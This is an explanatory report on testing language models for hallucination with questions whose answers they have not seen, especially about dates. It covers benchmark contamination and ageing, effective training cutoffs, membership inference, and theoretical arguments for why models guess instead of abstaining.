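# Testing language models for hallucination with questions they have not been trained on, especially about time

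## What these tests are and the terms they use

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text. Models sometimes make fluent false statements with no sign of doubt, and researchers call these statements hallucinations. To find out how often a model hallucinates, testers ask it questions whose answers they already know. Each question and its known answer form a test case.

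*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The question is whether the original series of the cartoon Ben 10 aired at some point from the first to the third year after 2000. The series premiered in December 2005 and ended in April 2008, so the right answer is no. Claude 3.5, a model Anthropic released in 2024, answered yes. It gave the correct dates for the premiere and the finale, but then stated that this run "clearly falls within the specified period from 2001 to 2003". The instructions in these experiments also expressly allowed the model to reply "I don't know". Such a reply, called an abstention, avoids misleading the user, though it doesn't answer the question.

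The false answer is odd because the dates in it were right. The model failed at comparing years, and nothing suggests that it lacked the facts about Ben 10. Researchers disagree about whether to grade this kind of error as hallucination or as faulty reasoning.

### What counts as a hallucination

Language researchers first used the word "hallucination" in tasks such as translation and summarising, where it meant output unfaithful to the source text. General-purpose models often work without a source text, so the meaning widened. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts hallucinations by what the false statement contradicts. An input-conflicting hallucination contradicts the prompt, as when a user asks for a summary of a note about a friend named Hill and the model writes about Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's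 own earlier text, as when a description of the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established facts. For example, a model asked for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal named Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

A careful reader can catch a wrong name in a summary from the conversation alone, but needs a reference work to check who the mother of Afonso II was. Fact-conflicting hallucinations, the kind that questions about the world bring out, therefore take more work to test for.

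Even within this kind, researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and the disagreement affects how answers to questions about time are scored. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training text ends in September 2023. A user asks in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers with Tokyo in 2021, although Paris had hosted the Games since. *HalluLens* does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. It calls the answer a failure of factuality and reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. The rest of this report uses the broader definition, in which a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support, so the Tokyo answer counts as one. The same answer can therefore raise a model's hallucination rate in one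 experiment but not in another. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that every evaluation should state which reference "world" it judges answers against. For a question about time, that means stating at least a source and a date.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The survey is small, but the gap is large. The distinction matters because "I am not sure" gives readers a reason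 to check the answer, while a confident falsehood does not. An abstention is therefore not a hallucination, even if a scoring scheme gives it the same zero as a wrong answer.

### How a model comes to hold facts

A model learns most of what it can state about the world in pretraining, when its developer fits it to trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from the web. Zhang and colleagues point out that this text contains a good deal of fabricated and outdated material. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output resembles the text, and the model learns facts to the extent that they help with this. It does not store them in a table that someone could later inspect. The main training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff, so the model cannot have learned about later events from that text.

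Closed-book answering means answering from memory alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 test that asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each model gave a different title and year, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for his birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. In open-book answering, the prompt contains supporting text supplied by the tester or fetched by a search system. An open-book test measures reading at least as much as memory, so a model's closed-book error rate does not apply to a product that looks things up.

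### Facts as triples

To produce thousands of questions, a tester needs facts in a form that a program can process. This is usually the fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Bob Dylan, won, Nobel Prize in Literature). Li and colleagues write the relation first, as in place_of_birth(barack_obama, honolulu), and take their triples from Wikipedia and similar sources. Facts that change over time also need dates. For the television series Ben 10, Li and colleagues' database has one record with the starting year, 2005, and another with the final year, 2008. Together these give the fact's validity interval, the period during which it holds. A finished series has a closed interval, but the interval for a current political officeholder has no known end. A triple about the officeholder that omits the dates will eventually become false, and nothing in the record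 will show that it has.

### Test oracles and metamorphic testing

Every test needs a way to decide whether the response is right, which software engineers call the test oracle. For the Ben 10 question, comparing "yes" with "no" would be enough. Judging the response is harder when many differently worded answers are acceptable, or when there are a million inputs and nobody has worked out the right answer for each. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, observes that human labelling quickly becomes unaffordable at that scale.

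Metamorphic testing is a way around the missing answers. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998, posted online in 2020). The tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the right output is known, and then checks that the output changes accordingly. Take a program f that should square numbers. Whatever the square of 8,317 may be, f(8,317) and f(−8,317) have to be equal, and if they differ the program has a fault. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, state the general form. A metamorphic relation R is a necessary property of a group of inputs and their outputs,

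R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2,

where some of the inputs are the starting ones (source inputs) and the tester constructs the others from them (follow-up inputs). A violation shows that something in the group is wrong without showing which output it is. A group that satisfies the relation proves much less, since a program that is wrong in a consistent way also passes.

The natural change to make to a factual question is to reverse its claim. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test generator of the same name that relies on such a relation. A question that agrees with a derived fact should get "yes", and one that contradicts it should get "no". Drowzee's database already contains the answer, so this is closer to using an ordinary oracle than to the situation Chen, Cheung and Yiu had in mind, where the answer is missing.

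Reversing a claim in everyday language is also less reliable than negating a number. One worked example in the 2025 paper reverses the question of whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms (expected answer yes) by asking whether they have different symptoms (expected answer no). But two diseases can easily share some symptoms and differ in others, and then "yes" is a fair answer to both questions. Terragni's results give an idea of how common such problems are. His group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all models from 2023 and 2024, and found an average failure rate of 18%. When the group checked 937 of the violations by hand, only around 62% were real faults, so the raw failure rate from such tests is not the same as the models' error rate.

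### Why a fixed question list loses value

The traditional way to test a model is to write a list of questions, publish it as a benchmark and use it for years. These public lists lose value for two reasons.

One problem is contamination, which happens when the questions, their answers or the evidence that settles them get into the training data of later models. Developers train on text from the public web, where the benchmarks are also posted. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the questions or answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. They removed an answer option and had GPT-4 guess it, and the guess matched the missing option exactly 57% of the time. Knowledge of the subject seems unlikely to explain this,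 especially when the missing option is a wrong answer that somebody made up. Bang and colleagues judge that TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, is no longer informative for the same reason, and they also found wrong answers in its key. Leaks range from exact copies to passages that overlap only in meaning, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes, and screening for matching words misses the second kind.

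The other reason is that the world changes. Until October 2026, the right answer to "Who is the latest winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature?" was László Krasznahorkai. Then the Swedish Academy chose Anne Carson, according to Prothom Alo's *Canadian Anne Carson wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Literature* (2026), and every stored copy of the old answer became wrong. Putting a year in the question ("Who won in 2025?") keeps the answer from going out of date but doesn't prevent contamination.

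Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this ageing in *When Benchmarks Age*. They took the time-sensitive questions from five popular benchmarks, searched the web for current answers and compared them with the stored ones. As of July 2025, between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched. One benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Age alone does not explain the differences, since the figure for TriviaQA, the oldest of the five, was 37%. The figures are somewhat rough because some mismatches will be search errors. Human reviewers found that the automatic search had reported its evidence correctly in about 90% of the cases they checked.

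Models that are up to date lose points when the answer key is outdated. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. A tester who relied on those scores would have counted these current answers as hallucinations. Supplying text with the question can make this worse. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and Jiang and colleagues found that the passages made models more likely to give obsolete answers. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts more often than with the answer key, by 2.7 percentage points, but with the passage it agreed with the key more often, by 12.2 points.

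*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of tests for programming tools, recommends fixed lists for comparing methods under stable conditions and changing lists for judging the newest models. That seems right for factual questions too, as long as someone maintains the answers. Questions can also be kept private, though *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that sending them to a model over its developer's interface may expose them. Even if questions are replaced often, a model may be able to answer the new ones from older information. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, found that older public knowledge is often enough to settle newly published claims. To keep answers from going out of date, *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) replaces each stored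 answer with a short program that recalculates it from live data whenever the test runs.

### Three difficulties, and five ways to make new questions

Li and colleagues, in the 2025 paper with the Ben 10 example, name three difficulties in testing for fact-conflicting hallucinations. The first is that building large question sets and keeping them current takes a lot of work. For example, one model falsely credited Haruki Murakami with the 2016 Nobel Prize. If he ever did win the prize, someone would have to find and correct every question that depends on his not having won. The second is checking the reasoning behind an answer, because a model can reach a correct "no" through false statements. The third is generating "complex and efficient test cases that the LLM has not been trained on", especially cases with intricate relations in time.

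The subject here is that last difficulty, making new questions. Li and colleagues argue that simple questions reveal little because models have read so much that they usually answer them correctly. They propose combining familiar facts in unfamiliar ways, which is one of several ways a question can be new to a model.

Testers have five main ways of producing such questions. They can apply logical rules to recorded facts and ask about the conclusions, as Drowzee does. They can write a question as a formula in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this will happen between one and three years from now", and have a program compute the answer from recorded dates. The Ben 10 question was made this way. They can use a database that stores validity intervals to generate questions about who held an office in a given year or which of two events came first. They can ask about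 events after the training cutoff. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that build fresh questions of this kind from the web every week or month. Or they can invent people, places and timelines, and either supply the invented facts in the prompt or ask about something that does not exist and see whether the model abstains.

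## What it means for a model not to have seen an answer

In an invented example, Maria Holm was mayor of a small town until 9 March 2021, and Peter Lund served from the next day until 3 March 2025. A tester asks a model, closed-book, who was mayor on 1 June 2022. The right answer is Lund, but whether the model has "seen" that answer depends on its training text, and there are four cases.

| Case | What the training text contains | A right response |
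|---|---|---|
| Absent and not derivable | Nothing about who has been mayor | "I don't know" |
| Absent but derivable | Lund's first and last day in office, but nothing about June 2022 | Lund |
| Present but rare | One page of council minutes from 1 June 2022 that names Lund as mayor | Lund, or "I don't know" if the model cannot recall it |
| Present in an outdated version | Many pages from before 2021 that call Holm the mayor | "I don't know", or that Holm was mayor in 2020 and may have left since |

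Naming a third person would be a hallucination in every row. Abstaining is never a hallucination, but it is a poor result when the text gives Lund's dates, because the model had everything it needed to answer. Where the text is outdated, the most likely wrong answer is a plain "Holm". Like the Tokyo answer about the Olympics, that answer is a hallucination by the broader definition but not by the one in *HalluLens*. If a few newer pages also name Lund, the right response is Lund, no matter how many older pages there are.

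*UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a real question about which position Kamala Harris held from 1991 to 1997. According to the accompanying passage, Alameda County hired her as a deputy district attorney in 1990, and San Francisco recruited her in February 1998. Neither 1991 nor 1997 appears in the passage, so the reader has to work out that the earlier job covers those years.

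Sometimes a model can work out the answer from the question itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model gets this question in a 2025 test and assumes that the tester already knows the outcome, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

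### Unseen and out-of-distribution

Researchers often use "out-of-distribution" loosely for any unseen content. Strictly, an input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different probability distribution than the training examples. For an image classifier trained on daytime photographs of roads, a photograph taken at night is out-of-distribution. A new daytime photograph is also unseen, but it comes from the same distribution as the training photographs.

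The question about the mayor is like the new daytime photograph. Many web pages list office-holders with their dates, so the question is ordinary even if the model has never read the answer. The Ben 10 question is closer to the opposite, because the show's dates are all over the web but few people would ask whether it aired "from the first to the third year after 2000".

Amalvy and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Known Facts*, built facts that models have not seen but that resemble known ones. They took dated facts from YAGO 4.5, a public knowledge base, and used a program that learns rules from past events to predict about 4,200 facts for 2026. To keep the predictions ordinary, they drew the types of fact in the same proportions as in a recent year and discarded combinations that the knowledge base does not allow. The facts may not stay unseen, because some plausible predictions come true and models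 trained later can read about them.

For a model trained on much of the web, it is hard to say what would count as a different distribution. Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot describe P. Publishing it helps less than one might expect, as Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. They wanted texts that the model had not trained on, from the same kinds of source as its training data. For each candidate they computed

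η = (number of the candidate's 13-grams that occur in the training data) / (number of its 13-grams),

where a 13-gram is a run of 13 consecutive tokens, and kept only candidates with η below 20%. For two sources, academic papers from arXiv and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, no candidate passed. Texts that were formally outside the training set still shared at least a fifth of their wording with it. Some of this will be stock phrases and standard formulas, so a high η does not show that the model had read the facts in a text. A low η does not show the opposite either, because the same fact can appear in other words.

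A tester who calls a question out-of-distribution should say whether it differs from the training data in subject, wording or number of reasoning steps. Whether the model has seen the answer is a narrower question and easier to investigate, although each of the usual checks can fail.

### Published cutoffs and effective cutoffs

The quickest check is to ask about something that happened after the model's published training cutoff. As Paleka and colleagues note, developers publish this date to warn users that later information may be unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model has read nothing newer. A single date also suggests that all the training text ends at the same point.

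Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a particular source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely. To find it for Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured how well various models predicted the first 512 tokens of each version. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N is

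PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better. Cheng and colleagues averaged perplexity over the articles for each month, excluding the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

For three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method gave March 2020. For the RedPajama models it gave 2019, although their training data included a full Wikipedia copy from March 2023. The group could look for the cause because the RedPajama data are public. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages whose new releases still contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates had missed copies with small differences. In the example of the town,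 the training data for such a model would contain "Mayor Holm" many times and "Mayor Lund" perhaps once.

This method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which developers of commercial models often withhold, so later groups have located cutoffs by asking models questions. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, had a model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025 and selected 1,713 by hand. They dropped questions that anyone could answer without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which a model's average score dropped.

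Several models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the declared cutoff was in mid-2024, scores dropped in September 2023, and the model's answer when asked for its cutoff was September 2021. Scores can drop even when the text was in the training data, because developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the earliest period and 95% in the latest.

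The newest measurements are by Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), whose *FinCutBench* has 9,000 four-option questions about finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve that falls from a high level to a low level to each model's monthly accuracy, and took the first month at the low level as the measured date. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much the date depends on the choice of questions.

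| Model | Published cutoff | Measured date | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

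The two OpenAI models could answer some questions about events after their published cutoffs. The evidence for this is strong for Astra but weaker for Sol, whose measured date varied in the resampling. For Haiku 4.5, the published date in the table is the date up to which Anthropic calls the model's knowledge reliable. Anthropic also states that the training data run to July 2025, so the model may have seen the answer to a question about May 2025, even though it will probably fail it. Accuracy can also decline slowly. Haiku 5.5 began to lose accuracy on events from October 2025, eight months before its measured date, and that date varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy.

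Testers who want to be sure that an answer is absent from a model's training data can go by the release date instead, since a finished model cannot have trained on later text. Paleka and colleagues recommend this, except where the standing instructions that companies place before a user's question contain newer facts. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the statement that Donald Trump was inaugurated on January 20, 2025, when the model's cutoff was November 2024. Asking the app for the current president would therefore not have tested what the model had learned in training.

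### Tests of membership in the training data

Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most of them assume that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. One well-known test averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a passage. Researchers rate these tests by AUC, the chance that a test gives a random text from the training data (a member) a higher score than a random text from outside it (a non-member). AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

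Rating a membership test requires a set of members and a set of non-members, which are easiest to collect by date. The popular WikiMIA collection uses Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so the two sets differ in age as well as in membership. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by sorting the pages without a language model. One of their methods, which checked whether the latest date mentioned in a page fell before 2023, recognised 52.3% of the members while mislabelling 5% of the non-members. At the same error rate, the best published membership test had recognised 43.2% of the members, and their simple classifier based on which words occur in a page recognised 94.7%.

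Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight collections they examined. Even a one-month gap can make two sets of text distinguishable. Papers posted to arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name from a conference with a deadline that month. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership tests, notes that their scores rise as the time gap between the two sets widens. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), a membership test separated Wikipedia pages held out of the training data from pages written after 2023. Neither set had been used for training, so the test was detecting when the pages were written rather than membership.

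Tests of whether a text was in the training data have little success once differences in age are removed. Shi and colleagues matched texts inside and outside OLMo 2's training data on wording and, where they could, on date and quality. The best of the 18 tests they tried reached an average AUC of 0.68. A stronger method trains many comparison models, some with the text in question and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied it to models of up to a billion parameters, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise concludes from the earlier literature that the high scores came largely from how researchers had built the two sets of texts.

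*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for the weak results. A model may see each text only once among a huge number of others, so the text leaves little trace. Texts inside and outside the training data also overlap so much that the boundary between them is unclear. This overlap is a serious problem for testing facts, because even a perfect membership test would only show that the council minutes naming Lund were not in the training data. The training data could still include a local newspaper or a list of mayors that names him.

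The confounding is especially severe for questions about time, because testers choose recent events to get unseen answers and older events for comparison. A membership test would show a difference between the two groups whether or not the model had read about either.

### Asking without context

Testers can check more directly by asking the model the question closed-book. If the model answers correctly, they treat the answer as already known and discard the question. Sometimes testers ask the model whether it knows the answer.

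*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' ability to answer questions with their statements about what they know, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation and share prices. In one prompt, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. In another, it had to pick a value together with a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing.

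A model could guess many answers correctly because many economic figures barely change from month to month. For 47% of the numerical facts, the option closest to last month's value was the right one, so Qian and colleagues left these facts out when scoring knowledge. Because the Federal Reserve's interest rate did not change in 78% of the months, they gave equal weight to increases, decreases and no change. After these corrections, a model that chose at random would score about 27%.

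GPT-5 chose correctly for 76% of the remaining facts but said it knew only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because it was right on about 75% of these facts from before its measured cutoff but only 33% of those from after it. Some of the 75% may come from following a trend, which the corrections only partly rule out. Picking a value from a list is also easier than producing it, so the figures measure recognition more than free recall.

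Llama 3.3 70B erred in the other direction, since it claimed to know facts up to early 2023 although its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. A tester who relied on a model's own statements would discard good questions for Llama and keep bad ones for GPT-5.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction telling the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. They concede that the date could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

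A model can fail to answer a question because the fact is absent from its training data, because the fact is too rare there for the model to recall, or because the model has learned to decline. A correct answer can come from memory, inference or luck. Asking the question in different forms helps narrow down the possible explanations, and so does comparing the model's score with that of a simple guessing rule, as Qian and colleagues did.

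### The memorisation experiment in UnSeenTimeQA

Uddin and colleagues wanted to know whether models answer dated questions by reasoning about time or by remembering the facts. They drew 150 questions from each of seven parts of three older question sets, TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA, all built on Wikipedia. GPT-4 answered them under up to four conditions:

- with no passage to read;
- with the true Wikipedia passage;
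- with a passage in which a random name replaced the right answer, so that Lionel Messi played for "FC Aftermath" instead of FC Barcelona in 2010;
- with that altered passage and a new name for the person as well, so that both passage and question were about "Teo Tsiuri".

In the two altered conditions, the replacement counted as the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The counterfactual questions could not be altered, because their passages do not contain the answers.

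| Question set | No passage | True passage | Altered answer | Altered answer and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, easy | 44 | 74 | 52 | 46 |
| TimeQA, hard | 39 | 71 | 56 | 37 |
| TempReason, event and time | 40 | 66 | 28 | 32 |
| TempReason, event and event | 35 | 69 | 40 | 37 |
| MenatQA, scope | 39 | 80 | 53 | 41 |
| MenatQA, order | 35 | 75 | 57 | 43 |
| MenatQA, counterfactual | 33 | 54 | – | – |

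Uddin and colleagues note that the first and last columns are similar, meaning GPT-4 did about as well with unfamiliar names as with no passage. They conclude that it had been answering from memory rather than from the text. They also had three people search the web for the answers to 150 questions each, reading at most five articles per question. The searchers found 88% to 98.8% of the answers, so GPT-4's training data probably included many of these facts, though this doesn't prove that it included any particular one.

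The scores without a passage are good evidence that GPT-4 remembered a fair share of the facts. The argument from the altered passages is much weaker. The model cannot have remembered an answer like "FC Aftermath", so each correct answer in the last two columns came from the passage, apart from a few possible lucky guesses. The 44% and the 46% for the easy TimeQA questions are close, but the model produced those answers in different ways. With only 150 questions per row, each figure also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

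The pattern across the columns does not fit the memory explanation well either. If GPT-4 went wrong on the altered passage because it remembered that Messi played for Barcelona, asking about the unknown Teo Tsiuri should have removed the conflict and raised accuracy back towards 74%. Instead, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 46%, and accuracy fell in five of the six rows that allow the comparison.

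Confusing text would explain this better. The replacements worked by exact match, so a passage that introduced Teo Tsiuri could later call him "Messi" or refer to Barcelona by a shorter name. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce inconsistencies, but found few when they checked by hand. A more convincing control would have been to test how many questions human readers could still answer from the altered passages. Counting how often GPT-4's wrong answer was the original one would also help, because answering "FC Barcelona" after reading the altered passage suggests memory, while naming some other club suggests confusion. Another way to avoid the problem is to write consistent invented material from the start, as Uddin and colleagues did for the questions in their own benchmark.

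In their other experiment, which used no altered text, Uddin and colleagues took 150 questions each from FreshQA, RealtimeQA and TAQA, three sets designed to be newer than the models' training text, and used the answers that were right in 2023. Two versions of GPT-4 answered without any passage, one with a cutoff of September 2021 and one with a cutoff of December 2023. The newer version gave 100% to 177% more correct answers. OpenAI has not published how the two versions differ, and Uddin and colleagues assume the cutoff is the main difference. Some of the gain may come from other improvements, but newer training text is the obvious explanation for questions about 2023. The newer version did not need to have read the question sets, because ordinary news reports from those years contained the answers.

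## Why unseen and time-bound facts draw false answers

A model that has never read who was mayor on 1 June 2022 could simply say that it does not know. Testing with unseen facts brings out hallucinations only if models tend to name somebody anyway. The usual argument for expecting this goes as follows:

1. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing else about the town implies that its mayor was Peter Lund, so a model has to recall the name.
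2. A model that has stored neither the name nor anything that implies it can only guess or abstain.
3. Training and grading often reward guessing over abstaining.
4. The model therefore guesses, and since there are many wrong names and only one right one, the guess is almost always false.

Most of the dispute is about rewards, because the rest is close to true by definition. Two qualifications matter for questions about time. First, many dated facts follow a pattern. US presidential terms begin on 20 January every four years, and last month's interest rate is usually a good guess for this month's. Second, if the question allows only "yes" or "no", as the Ben 10 question did, a blind guess is right about half the time.

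### The statistical argument

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this argument for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of other answers, as birthdays more or less are. They also assume that the training text contains only right answers and statements of "I don't know", so any errors must come from the learning itself.

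The proof starts from an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and false ones when half are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of statements that this method sorts wrongly, the model's own rate of false output, err, satisfies

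err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

No method can reliably tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones when the training text never mentions them, so err_iiv is large for these birthdays, and the model must produce errors unless δ is large too. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces the statements it rates above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions just by rescaling their probabilities.

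To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

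err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and with 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model does no worse than roughly sr, so a better proof could not raise the bound by much.

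Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) restates that result in terms of the "missing mass", the total probability of facts that the training text leaves out. A calibrated model hallucinates at about that rate. But the error term in the earlier version grows with the size of the training text, and for a large enough text the bound does not rule out any hallucination rate.

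Testers can take less from the theorem than its title suggests. It concerns questions that occur in the same proportions as in the training text, so someone who picks only unseen facts should expect far more errors than sr. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 2 and the whole bound negative, so the theorem does not apply to Drowzee's questions or to the one about Ben 10. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions, but it covers models that are too limited to represent the right rule, rather than models that lack a fact. Vempala called their work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it.

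### Whether a model can learn to abstain

Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining. A program that answers a fixed list of questions by lookup, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but a finished product doesn't have to be calibrated. Developers put base models through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

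Kalai and colleagues reply that scoring encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". This shows that an incentive to guess exists, but whether it explains how commercial models behave is conjecture, since outsiders cannot see what developers reward. There is also evidence against this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly all of the latest questions in *LLMLagBench*.

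Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to teach Qwen3-14B, an open model, to abstain under a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers. In one approach, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers. The system showed an answer only if the copy rated it likely enough to be right. It answered 30.9% of 2,000 trivia questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence. Errors among the answers it gave fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the system beat the simpler filter but scored worse than a system that never answers.

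Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, but saw no consistent gain. They used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. The failure of learned abstention to carry over to different questions matters more for tests with unseen facts, because those questions differ from the ones on which a model learned to abstain.

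A model may also answer a question despite some internal indication that it cannot. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Just before each reply began, they compared the model's highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for a word that begins an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81. Yet the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

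Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. They confirmed that these components affect the choice by switching them off. The components that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the tendency to answer. Amplifying the later signal up to a thousandfold left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged, which counts against the idea that the signal is merely too weak. Their questions also had no definite answer or came with insufficient text. They did not test ordinary facts that a model happens not to have learned, so applying the result to the mayor example is an inference.

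### What dates add

Kalai's birthday stays the same, but the town's mayor changes. The right answer is Holm or Lund depending on the date, and Holm's name may be far more common in the training text. To work out from Lund's term that he was mayor on 1 June 2022, the model needs his first and last days in office and has to check that the date falls between them. If the question is simply who the mayor is, the model also needs today's date.

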